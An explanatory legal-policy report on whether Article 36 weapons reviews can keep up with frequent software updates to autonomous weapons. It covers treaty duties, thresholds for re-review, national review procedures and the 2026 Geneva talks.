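# Can review of autonomous weapons before use keep pace with wartime software updates?

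## What a weapons review is and why software updates strain it

A weapons review is a legal check that a state makes before using a new weapon, to find out whether international law would forbid its use. The relevant law is mainly the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which consists of the treaties and customs that limit how armies may fight and that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded. A few of its rules ban specific weapons by name. But *International Law and Weapons Review*, by the legal scholar Jevglevskaja, points out that general and rather abstract rules govern most of the weapons in states' arsenals, so each state has to work out what those rules mean for a particular missile or drone.

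The practice developed around equipment that changed slowly. It now has to cover autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets after activation without further action by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, includes mines and the close-in guns that some militaries already use for defence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that autonomous weapons do not have to use artificial intelligence. The difficulty for reviewers comes from newer ones that choose targets using a trained model, which the manufacturer can replace in an afternoon.

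### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out the duty to review weapons. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. A means of warfare is equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack but is not itself a weapon. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) gives the example of a surveillance system that supplies information for choosing targets. A method is how forces use the weapon or equipment.

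The four verbs spread the duty over the whole life of a procurement. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, the standard handbook by Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006), takes "study" to mean the stage at which a weapon is still a concept, and "development" to mean the building and testing of prototypes. Acquisition includes buying a finished product off the shelf, in which case the buyer must do its own review before signing and may not rely on the seller's assurance or another state's finding. Adoption brings the weapon into the arsenal. A state that builds its own weapons should review them at the concept stage, again as prototypes take shape, and in any case before it enters into a production contract. Early review helps a ministry avoid spending money for years on a weapon it may never lawfully use. Later reviews are needed because a weapon's characteristics and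 expected uses change while engineers work on it, so an early answer can become outdated. Lawand and colleagues also recommend a fresh review when new evidence about performance or effects emerges, even after procurement has ended.

The handbook, following the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, limits the review to a weapon's normal or expected use. Reviewers do not have to consider every possible abuse, because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully.

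Weapons review is older than the treaty. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of states renounced explosive projectiles under 400 grammes and reserved the right to reach agreements on future improvements in armaments. During the First World War, the United States Army's chief legal office advised that a new armour-piercing round was lawful. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) describes the case in its answers to a research institute's questionnaire. It quotes a 1920 army history, according to which pilots still hesitated to use the round because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

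Regular review in the United States dates from 16 October 1974, when a Pentagon instruction required each military department to have its senior uniformed lawyer examine every weapon it planned to acquire. Sweden set up a formal procedure the same year. States adopted the Protocol on 8 June 1977, and it entered into force on 7 December 1978. The United States signed but never ratified it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), the United States treats its reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 binds states outside the treaty. Pentagon policy is also narrower than Article 36, because it covers the acquisition of weapons and weapon systems but doesn't specifically require review of new methods of warfare. In practice, the department's lawyers often consider the method when they review the weapon.

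### The questions a reviewer asks

U.S. Department of Defense lawyers ask three questions: whether the weapon belongs to a class the law specifically prohibits, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Belgium's list is nearly the same. At a 2016 round table the ICRC helped organise, Lieutenant Marie Van Hoofstat of the Belgian defence ministry added a question about widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, which the Protocol also prohibits.

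Reviewers can answer the first question mostly by looking up the law. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Anti-personnel mines are unlawful for states that have joined the treaty against them, so reviewers in two countries can correctly reach different answers about the same mine.

Superfluous injury, or unnecessary suffering, concerns the harm a weapon does to enemy fighters. The reviewer weighs the expected wounds against the military purpose. This requires medical evidence, such as the likely size of a wound and the share of victims who would die. An ordinary explosive charge raises little doubt because doctors and lawyers know its effects. A weapon that injures in an unfamiliar way takes much more work to review.

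A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The problems with autonomous weapons mostly concern whether they meet this definition.

If no treaty or customary rule applies, the handbook directs the reviewer to the Martens clause, a provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers still disagree about whether the clause is a test that a weapon can fail or guidance for how the law should develop.

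A review can find a weapon unlawful, lawful, or lawful with restrictions. Any restrictions belong in the rules of engagement or operating procedures issued with the weapon. American reviewers have less power to set restrictions than the handbook assumes, because a Pentagon lawyer acting alone generally cannot impose them and can only advise commanders to adopt them.

Behind these questions stand three rules about how forces conduct attacks:

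- Distinction obliges the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects at all times, and to attack only combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions are the steps that planners must take, as far as feasible, to verify the target and to choose means and methods that spare civilians.

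Sources disagree about whether a weapons review should cover these three rules. The Pentagon holds that targeting questions generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because the answers depend on the facts of a particular operation. Boulanin holds that a review of an autonomous weapon should consider whether the system can comply with the rules. He reasons that a soldier with a rifle picks the target, so the rifle's lawful use depends on the soldier, whereas the lawful use of an automated targeting system depends mainly on how well the system works. His argument is hard to rebut for a drone that picks its own target. The practical difference between the two positions may be smaller than it looks, since a Pentagon lawyer who asks whether such a drone is inherently indiscriminate will want much the same evidence.

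### Three processes that share the word "review"

In American debate, "review" can mean several things, and people who complain that review is slow often don't say which kind they mean. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton 2026) distinguishes them. The weapons review assesses whether forces could lawfully use the weapon. The senior review, which Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons, assesses whether the system satisfies Defense Department policy. It takes place once before development and again before fielding. Testing establishes what the system can and cannot do.

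Suppose an American company builds a small attack drone for the Army. An operator marks out a square of ground five kilometres on each side and activates the drone over it for thirty minutes. The drone uses a camera and a trained model to search for self-propelled guns and dives on the first vehicle that the model classifies as one.

The testers fly the drone over a range with real guns, trucks, tractors and decoys, at noon and at dusk. They measure how often the model finds a gun, how often it mistakes something else for a gun, and how close to the aim point the drone lands. In their test report, they give each result with the conditions in which they measured it, and note that nobody has flown the drone over snow or a town.

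The Army's lawyer receives a file containing the test report, a description of the drone and a statement of how units will use it. The Navy's more detailed rules would also call for a parts list, a comparison of accuracy with similar weapons that have already passed review, and information about the effects on people and objects. No treaty bans the drone, and its charge wounds in familiar ways. The lawyer has little evidence except the test report for judging whether the drone's effects are indiscriminate. The lawyer then signs a legal opinion, which might find the drone lawful for use in open country and advise the Army to write that limit into its procedures.

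Senior officials then separately decide whether the department's policy on autonomy allows the system to go ahead, and they issue a written approval or refusal. They may refuse a drone that the lawyer found lawful, but they cannot make an unlawful one lawful.

Six weeks after the weapon is fielded, enemy crews start to hang nets over their guns, and the model fails to detect them. The company retrains it on footage from the front and sends out a new version. The airframe, charge and fuse are unchanged, so the lawyer's first two answers still hold. The third answer relied on a test report for the old model, which is no longer in use. Wood and Hamilton observe that all three processes draw on the same underlying evidence. In this example, the update makes that evidence out of date for both the lawyer and the senior officials. Wood and Hamilton think time pressure is greatest in the senior review.

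### Why a trained model differs from a shell

An artillery shell's mass, filling and fuse are fixed at the factory, and people choose its target. Testers fire a sample and measure how widely the rounds scatter and how far the fragments fly. Those figures hold, within limits, for every later shell the factory makes to the same design. Engineers can usually predict which figures a change to the fuse will affect.

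A trained targeting model is a large set of numerical weights that a computer has adjusted over many example images until the output matches the labels. Nobody can tell from a design drawing what the model will treat as a gun. According to Wood and Hamilton, even a small change to the data or the training process can shift behaviour in significant ways that are hard to trace. After a manufacturer trains the model to handle nets, someone has to test again whether it still handles tractors as it did before.

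Buchan gives further reasons why such systems are hard to review. Developers often cannot explain why a model gives the answers it does, and a good test record without an explanation may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be thin, synthetic or biased, making the model unpredictable in unfamiliar surroundings. Some systems keep learning after deployment, so the version in the field drifts from the tested version. An enemy can also tamper with what the camera sees, as in Buchan's example of an altered school bus that the system misidentifies as a military transport.

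Even if a model never changes, no single error rate settles its legal position. Suppose the invented drone's model recognises 98 of every 100 guns and mistakes one of every 100 civilian vehicles for a gun. Along a stretch of front with 20 guns and 5 tractors, it would find about 20 guns and mark a tractor roughly once in twenty searches. If the same 20 guns were near a road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would still find about 20 guns but also mark about 20 civilian vehicles, so half its matches would be wrong. This is why Boulanin wants reviewers to establish that automated target recognition is accurate and reliable in the environment where forces will use it, and why forces have mostly kept such systems to simple, uncluttered surroundings.

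Views differ on how much doubt the law tolerates. The ICRC, which takes the strictest view, considers a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain tantamount to blind firing, and it wants a treaty to ban such weapons. Buchan is less strict. He puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict the system to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control, before concluding that forces may not use it at all. On either view, the reviewer needs measurements from the version that forces will use, taken in conditions like those they will use it in.

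Those measurements take time, and Wood and Hamilton warn that the testing a review requires can take longer than the provider needs to build the next version. Delaying an update can also leave a model less accurate, because models often need retraining on current data from the front. Only material changes are at issue, meaning those that alter a system's use or effects so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Lawyers disagree about where that line falls.

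Review keeps up with updates if reviewers decide on each material change before forces use that version. The review delay, which is the time from submitting a version to receiving a decision, must therefore be shorter than the time from submission to first use. The delay depends partly on review capacity, the number of versions that reviewers can decide on in a given period. If an office can decide on two versions a month and manufacturers submit four, the backlog grows by two every month, and the delay grows with it however quickly the lawyers handle each file.

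## What the law requires when a weapon's software changes

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare. Its drafters never defined "new", and the article does not address software or versions. A military lawyer who receives a retrained targeting model therefore has to decide whether the state has a duty to review weapons, whether that duty covers the model, and whether the change is large enough to make an approved weapon new. Lawyers disagree on all three questions, but the last matters most for the pace of review.

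### Which states have a duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds the more than 170 states that have joined the treaty. They include Russia and Ukraine, which are at war and keep modifying their drones to counter each other's. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined.

Customary international law might still bind states outside the treaty. A customary rule exists where states consistently behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. This is hard to show when nearly every state has joined a treaty containing the same rule, because members may only be following the treaty and few non-members remain whose behaviour could prove anything more. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, as Buchan explains. International courts have nevertheless sometimes accepted very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of a parallel customary rule, and the argument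 is stronger if successive treaties repeat the provision. Buchan counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as an earlier treaty with a review obligation. That seems generous, since its parties only reserved the right to reach agreements on future armaments.

State practice offers little evidence that customary law requires states to review new weapons. Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 states that do so, which means most parties to the treaty probably don't meet its requirement. Buchan knows of only two states outside the treaty that carry out reviews, the United States and Israel. The Pentagon calls review a best practice but "does not consider customary law to require these reviews as such". That statement appears in *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023), an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the American military academy, West Point. Israel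 told a Geneva meeting in 2016 that review is the best way to make sure a state uses only lawful weapons, but did not call it an obligation. Jevglevskaja looked for the extensive and virtually uniform practice that a customary rule requires, and found none. Some other experts accept a narrower customary rule, but Jevglevskaja found no support even for a duty that begins only when a state is about to field the weapon.

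The ICRC argues that a general duty to review weapons also follows from Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. Buchan partly agrees, reading Article 1 as obliging every state to check a weapon against the law of war before fielding it. Article 36 requires more, because it applies from the study stage onwards and covers every rule of international law that binds the state. Two U.S. Army officers, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, make an argument similar to the ICRC's in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They think that states' general commitments, including the promise not to use unlawful weapons, together imply a responsibility to assess new weapons.

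Jevglevskaja's case on customary law looks stronger, because nobody seems to have produced the state practice that would establish a customary duty. The ICRC's argument does not need that practice. The duty that Buchan draws from that argument is modest, but it would cover most of what matters for software updates, because an army retrains a model in order to send it to the front, and the duty requires a check before fielding. If even this duty does not exist, American review of updates rests only on Pentagon directives, which the department can rewrite without asking any other state.

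### Whether software counts as a weapon

A targeting model inside an attack drone is clearly part of the weapon. Buchan counts any instrument that forces can use to conduct attacks as a weapon, along with every integral part of the system around it. The Netherlands and Switzerland similarly said in 2017 that reviewers of a missile system have to consider any targeting sensor it includes. The drone cannot find a target without its model, so a change to the model is a change to the weapon.

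Decision-support software, which proposes targets or actions to a human but does not fire, is harder to classify. Buchan discusses three programs that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human analysts check the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and officers decide whether to attack, but Buchan still classes all three programs as means of warfare because they directly affect Israel's ability to attack. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside the definition.

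Buchan's reading makes sense for the treaty's parties, because a review that covered the bomb but not the program that proposes its targets would miss the part most likely to change from month to month. But the reading does not apply to states that review only weapons and weapon systems, as the United States does. The U.S. Army's definition of a weapon system includes the components that the weapon needs to kill, injure or destroy. A bomb can explode without a target list from a headquarters computer, so an American reviewer could reasonably leave out the program that makes the list. The United States and an ally that follows Buchan's reading could then install the same update to that program, and only the ally would review it.

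An update can also change the method of warfare while the weapon stays the same. Buchan distinguishes a method from a particular unit's tactics, and gives swarm attacks by AI-enabled drones as an example of a method. If a manufacturer's update let drones already in service attack as a swarm, Article 36 would require a review of the new method, even if every drone's camera, model and charge were unchanged. Pentagon policy does not specifically require a review when only the method is new.

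Software developed for civilian use raises a similar problem. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano compare AI systems with cyber weapons and conclude that software developed for other purposes should be reviewed when a state acquires it for use in conflict. The duty to review therefore depends on how the state intends to use the software. A map program bought for navigation would not need a review at purchase, but it would need one after an update that makes it mark enemy vehicles for attack.

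Because of cases like these, Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja think states should worry less about the categories. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), they warn that an overly legalistic reading of "new" or "means" may make reviews less useful. They favour a functional approach, in which lawyers ask what a system does, whether international law regulates that function, and whether the system can comply. This approach suits software whose function changes over time. It would also give the same lawyers more systems to review, since armies use AI in surveillance, logistics and command as well as in weapons.

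### When an update makes a weapon new again

McKee and Colclough describe a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tires on its tanks, and the other side's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as military objectives. Engineers can retrain the weapons' model on pictures of tanks with tires. The troops want the new version within hours, because the enemy will soon try a different disguise.

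In an invented example, the approved model finds 95 of every 100 tanks and mistakes one of every 100 civilian vehicles for a tank. When the tanks have tires on them, it finds only 20. The retrained model finds 90, but it now associates tires with tanks and mistakes three of every 100 civilian vehicles for tanks, mostly tractors and lorries carrying spare tires. Near a road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, false matches rise from 20 to 60. An engineer in a hurry would look at the tank figure first and might well report that the update had restored the drone's capability.

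States and scholars have worded the threshold for a new review in several ways. The handbook by Lawand and colleagues treats a weapon as new if a modification alters its function, or if it is modified after passing a review. Read literally, the second condition covers every software patch. The British defence ministry wrote in 2016 that it reviews a system again after any change in the system's use or capability.

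The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, sets a looser standard. It calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that do not alter operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano think the same standard can apply to AI systems, though they admit that the boundary is hard to define in practice. Buchan's test of material change is similar. A program that protects a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue the enemy into the enemy's networks, but an AI-enabled drone does not need one if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Most updates to a targeting model fall between these two examples.

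The Pentagon's law of war directive, as McKee and Colclough describe it, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons and sets no threshold for how much a weapon must change. Under US Army Regulation 27-53, the earlier legal opinion lapses when a fielded weapon is "no longer the same system or capability described in the legal review request", which McKee and Colclough summarise as a modification that substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The Lieber Institute's article on field modifications favours a test based on whether the mission, purpose or performance parameters have changed. That test would require a new review for an artillery round that soldiers have altered to scatter submunitions, but not for one that modestly extends a howitzer's range.

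Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 in an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the GGE on LAWS. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, calls for a review of modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

The table applies each wording to four updates to an autonomous drone approved for attacking tanks. The bug fix stops the video link from freezing in cold weather. The retraining is meant to counter the tires. The new target class is supply trucks, and the new warhead throws fragments, whereas the old one pierced armour. "Yes" means the update needs a new review, and "unclear" means a competent lawyer could argue either way.

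| Test | Bug fix | Retraining on new images | New target class | New warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawand and colleagues: any later modification, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British ministry: any change in use or capability | No | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Tallinn Manual*: significant changes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Buchan: material change | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
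| U.S. Army: substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Lieber Institute: mission, purpose or performance parameters | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| GGE on LAWS draft: significant impact on targeting functions or effects | No | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests give nearly the same result for three of the four updates. Supply trucks look much like civilian lorries, so the drone's error rates for tanks are a poor guide to how it will behave when it targets trucks, and its intended use has changed. A fragmentation warhead raises the question of superfluous injury again. Only the literal reading of the handbook would require lawyers to review the bug fix, and probably no ministry could work that way. But if the bug was in the code that prepares images for the model, fixing it could change what the drone attacks, and the lawyer would have to treat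 the fix like a retraining.

When the enemy keeps changing its disguises, retraining is the update armies will want most often, but the tests give different answers on whether it requires a new review. Under the Army rule, one lawyer could say that the intended use is unchanged because the drone still attacks tanks. Another could answer that 40 more false matches along one road substantially change the anticipated effects. McKee and Colclough do not settle the question, but suggest that the Army work out at what point retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics calls for a new review.

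The result also depends on what the lawyer compares the new version with. The retrained model is much better at finding tanks than the one now failing at the front. But it finds slightly fewer tanks than the model that passed review, and makes three times as many mistakes about civilian vehicles. Under the Army regulation, the lawyer compares the new version with the original request, which gives a good deal of influence to whoever drafted that request. The retrained version still fits a request for "a drone that finds and attacks tanks", but not one that listed the model's version number and error rates.

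Whichever of these thresholds an army uses, it still has to take the measurements, because until it tests an update it can only guess that the change is minor. A generous threshold can therefore save the lawyers time, but it saves the testers little. In the tires example, the testers may well be the ones who cannot finish in a few hours.

### Who can decide within hours

The law does not require a slow review, because Article 36 sets no deadline and prescribes no procedure. Buchan thinks that a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser can carry out the review if they have the expertise. But W. Hays Parks, who was responsible for the U.S. Army's weapons reviews from 1979 to 2003, read the negotiating history of Article 36 as making review a national responsibility, for a ministry to carry out. The Lieber Institute's article on field modifications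 takes a middle position, in which a lawyer with the troops decides whether a modification needs a new national review, and the ministry carries out any review that is needed. McKee and Colclough would also move some of the work closer to the front.

Cyber operations offer a precedent for quick decisions. Engineers often tailor a cyber tool to one target and may have to modify it repeatedly, even during hostilities. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* thought that advice from a lawyer at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. Vestner and Borgesano say that Germany reviews cyber tools while planning the operation, and they consider this a useful model for AI systems.

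The comparison has limits. A lawyer who advises on a cyber attack against one network usually knows the target and can ask what else is connected to it. A retrained drone model may go to every unit that flies the drone, over farmland and towns, and no single operational lawyer sees all those places. Buchan also doubts that commanders and their advisers will have the technical knowledge to review AI systems, or access to people who do. Germany's approach seems to fit a retrained model best when the army limits the new version to one sector and one operation, so that the lawyer can compare the test conditions with those in that sector.

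Some systems keep learning in the field, so they change without an engineer sending an update. Australia's guide therefore extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole service life. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change. That approach can work for versions that arrive on a known date, but it is harder to apply to a weapon that changes a little every day, since no single day's change may look material. The December draft partly addresses this by calling on states to ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.

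### What states decided in Geneva in November 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. A protocol on autonomous weapons could have settled when a modified weapon needs a new review, though it would have bound only the states that joined it.

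The December draft only recommended reviewing modified weapons, listing reviews among the measures that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". At the group's last session, delegates argued over how large a modification had to be to require a review. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows the United Kingdom asking for "material impact", arguing that reviewers know that standard better. Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about the word "substantial". A reviewer could not use either adjective to determine how many extra mistakes about tractors are too many.

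Ukraine, whose front-line units modify drones themselves, has much to lose from slow review. It still defended the separate paragraph on modified weapons as an important safeguard and opposed merging it with the one on new weapons. Its delegate called weapons review an emerging standard of international law and pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none.

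The wording seems to have become stronger by 4 September, the last day of the session. In the United Nations transcript for that day, Türkiye's delegate lists the review paragraph among those that use "must". The delegate then stated for the record that such paragraphs reflect existing obligations, that they apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations, and that accepting them did not mean accepting a customary rule. On that understanding, the new "must" adds nothing to Türkiye's existing legal obligations.

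The group adopted its report that day, and the treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. But the conference works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" through a night of redrafting. In the early hours of 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

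The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the conference endorsed the elements from the September report. The experts will meet for ten days a year and, in 2028, report and recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The United States had proposed a non-binding text with a first version by the end of 2029, arguing that states could revise it more easily as technology and military practice changed. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a draft protocol in 2027.

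The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the result as a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The result changes little for software updates before 2028. Parties to the Protocol must still decide for themselves when an update makes a weapon "new", and other states can follow their own policies.

The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. This proposal had wide support but is not in the group's final text. Under such a ban, an army that had no time to measure a retrained model's mistakes would struggle to show that it could lawfully use the model, regardless of which software changes require a new review. A binding protocol would also add to reviewers' existing backlog. Buchan holds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change. On that view, each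 state that joined the protocol would have to re-examine the autonomous weapons it had already approved, including those whose software had not changed.

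## Surveys of states: who reviews weapons and how

Only about 20 states are publicly known to review their own weapons, although more than 170 have joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires it. At a round table in Sanremo, Italy, in September 2016, Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, estimated the number at 15 to 20 of the 174 states that had then ratified the protocol.

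Giacca gave six examples but did not explain how the estimate was made. One of the six was the United States, which never ratified the Protocol, so the estimate is not strictly a share of the 174. It also covers only states "known" to conduct reviews, so it leaves out any that review weapons without disclosing it and may include some that rarely use their review procedures.

Other counts are similar. In 2015 Boulanin knew of fewer than 20 states with a formal review mechanism, though having a mechanism is not quite the same as carrying out reviews. Buchan's 2026 figure of fewer than 20 comes from *Keeping up with conflict*, a July 2019 article in The Strategist. The newest estimate seems to date from April 2024. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, put the number at around 20 at an event in Vienna and said it was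 difficult to be definite. These estimates are too rough to show whether the number has risen since 2016, and they may not be independent, since people in a small field tend to repeat each other's figures.

Better numbers should exist, because Article 84 of the Protocol already obliges parties to share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024) reports that Laurent Gisel of the ICRC pointed out this obligation in October 2024. It also reports a plan to open an online portal in 2025 where states could exchange information about their reviews. But many review procedures are internal orders. Belgium's rests on an order from its chief of defence and Germany's on a service regulation, and a government might not think to send either abroad.

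### The SIPRI questionnaire

The fullest account of how states carry out reviews is the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sent a questionnaire to national authorities and wrote up the answers country by country. Each entry covers who does the reviews, how the state reads Article 36, and what methods and evidence the reviewers use. The compendium covers seven European countries (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), New Zealand and the United States. Earlier surveys had much less information. Article 36 (2016), a British organisation named after the treaty article, counted six states that had given even a short outline of their procedures in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

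The nine states are not a representative sample. SIPRI meant the compendium partly to let states show their commitment to the law, and a government with no review procedure had little reason to take part. The compendium does not list the states that SIPRI approached, so readers cannot work out a response rate. None of the nine is in Asia, Africa or Latin America. China, Russia, France, Israel and Türkiye, which all make and export weapons, are absent.

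An absent state may still have a review procedure. Israel carries out reviews, according to Buchan. Australia is missing too, although its diplomats had told the Geneva talks a month before publication that the country "fully supports and adheres to" the duty to review (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva, *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017*, 2017). Some governments may have commercial reasons for keeping quiet. At Sanremo, Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov of the Russian Association of International Law said some states argue that reviews might compromise their arms exports, though he thought reviewing was in their interest as well.

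Adding Australia and Israel to the nine states in the compendium gives eleven. If the estimate of 15 to 20 is right, another four to nine states review weapons.

A more serious limitation is that the entries mostly describe rules. Norway's committee must meet at least twice a year, but the compendium does not record whether it did. Only a few sentences report what reviewers have done. Sweden's reviewers handle around two or three weapons a year. The Dutch have approved very few weapons without conditions and have reviewed a method of warfare only once.

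### Who decides, and on what evidence

In the United States, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each review weapons under their own regulation, and in each service an authorised lawyer writes an opinion on the weapon. In the Army, this is the job of the Office of the Judge Advocate General, the service's senior uniformed lawyer. Weapon developers may consult lawyers informally before they ask for a formal opinion. The reviewing lawyer then works with the supplier, the purchasing agency and the units that will use the weapon, and may consult safety officers, software developers and engineers. Pentagon policy generally does not specify what evidence the lawyer must see. Lawyers often ask colleagues in other offices to concur, but a service that wants a weapon another service has reviewed still needs its own opinion.

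In the United Kingdom, a team of military lawyers from the three services reviews weapons at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, an office outside the Ministry of Defence's headquarters. The lawyers consult procurement staff, doctors, government scientists and the companies that build the equipment. Before anyone signs the written advice, these experts must confirm its facts. A second lawyer at the centre then checks the advice. For a retrained targeting model, an engineer would have to confirm the error rates in the advice, which seems a sensible safeguard against a lawyer misreading a test report.

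In Sweden, a government-appointed delegation outside the armed forces reviews weapons. It includes experts in law, medicine, military affairs and arms technology. The armed forces, the procurement agency and other authorities must report all their weapon projects to it. The authority that wants the weapon must make sure the necessary tests have been done, and the delegation can ask for more if the results fall short of scientific standards or are hard to interpret. The delegation then either approves the project or declines and urges the authority to change the design or limit the weapon's use. Its decisions are not legally binding, and the authority can appeal to the government.

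Germany's defence ministry set up a permanent steering group to review weapons in March 2015. The ministry's international law branch runs it, and the directorates for policy, equipment, planning and operations send representatives. The group receives a technical description of the weapon's intended use, actual effects and reliability, along with an account of its environmental effects and any relevant medical opinions. The group's legal assessment binds the ministry unless someone overrules it, but it does not determine whether Germany buys the weapon. Few weapons fail on legal grounds alone. The group mostly asks whether there is a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which forces could use the weapon lawfully. An autonomous drone that works well over open country but badly near towns could pass that test if the army expected to fight enough of its battles in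 open country.

The Dutch procedure has the most layers. A working group with members from the services, the procurement organisation and the medical organisation investigates the weapon and drafts an opinion. The draft goes to a commission chaired by the chief of defence, and then to the minister, whose decision binds the armed forces. Both the working group and the commission decide by consensus. Nearly every approval has conditions attached, which go into operating instructions or directives that also bind the forces.

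In Australia, Defence Legal, the defence department's legal service, reviews weapons. Devitt and Copeland (2021) write in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that the reviewer compares the normal or expected use of an autonomous weapon with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. This goes further than Pentagon reviews usually do. Devitt and Copeland also say the law requires users to be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it.

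A committee brings doctors, engineers and planners together, but its members have to find time to meet. A single lawyer can start on a file the same day but depends on others to explain the test results. For software, the choice between a committee and a single lawyer may matter less than whether anyone involved understands trained models. Belgium's commission has six permanent members, including a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology. The Swiss entry mentions experts in chemistry, medicine and physics. Only the American entry lists software developers. Other countries could consult developers under general wording about technical experts, and some have probably started to since 2017.

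Dutch reviewers do not usually assess a weapon's reliability in the legal review, because the procurement process already examines it closely. This is reasonable for a rifle, since a rifle that jams endangers its user more than it endangers civilians. But an unreliable targeting model endangers civilians too, so legal reviewers need to know its error rates. The Dutch reviewers already consider targeting problems that come from the weapon itself, so they could probably include the model's errors among them.

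### Modified weapons and urgent requests

The table compares how the procedures handle changes to a weapon and urgent requests from forces. The first nine rows draw on Boulanin and Verbruggen, except for a detail on Belgium from the Sanremo round table. The last row draws on a July 2020 instruction that the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom of information law. "None described" means only that the source mentions no such rule.

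| State | Does the finding bind? | When does a weapon already reviewed go back? | Urgent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | No, but the forces usually follow it | A modification alters its function, or new information could affect the advice | Legal advisers can answer if the commission cannot meet in time |
| Germany | Yes, unless overruled | The modification is significant | None described |
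| Netherlands | Yes, once the minister decides | Someone requests it, the reviewers choose to, or the approval sets a date | Fast track if the service justifies the request |
| New Zealand | Yes, with no appeal | None described | Fast track for operational reasons |
| Norway | No, but it carries significant weight | Circumstances change significantly, or Norway takes on new legal obligations | None described |
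| Sweden | No | An authority plans a modification | None described |
| Switzerland | A purchase needs a positive finding | The modification alters performance or intended use | None described |
| United Kingdom | Not stated | The forces modify it for a different use | Fast track |
| United States | A purchase must first meet the legal requirements | Depends on the extent of the modification | No fast track |
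| Australia | Not stated | The modification is material | None described |

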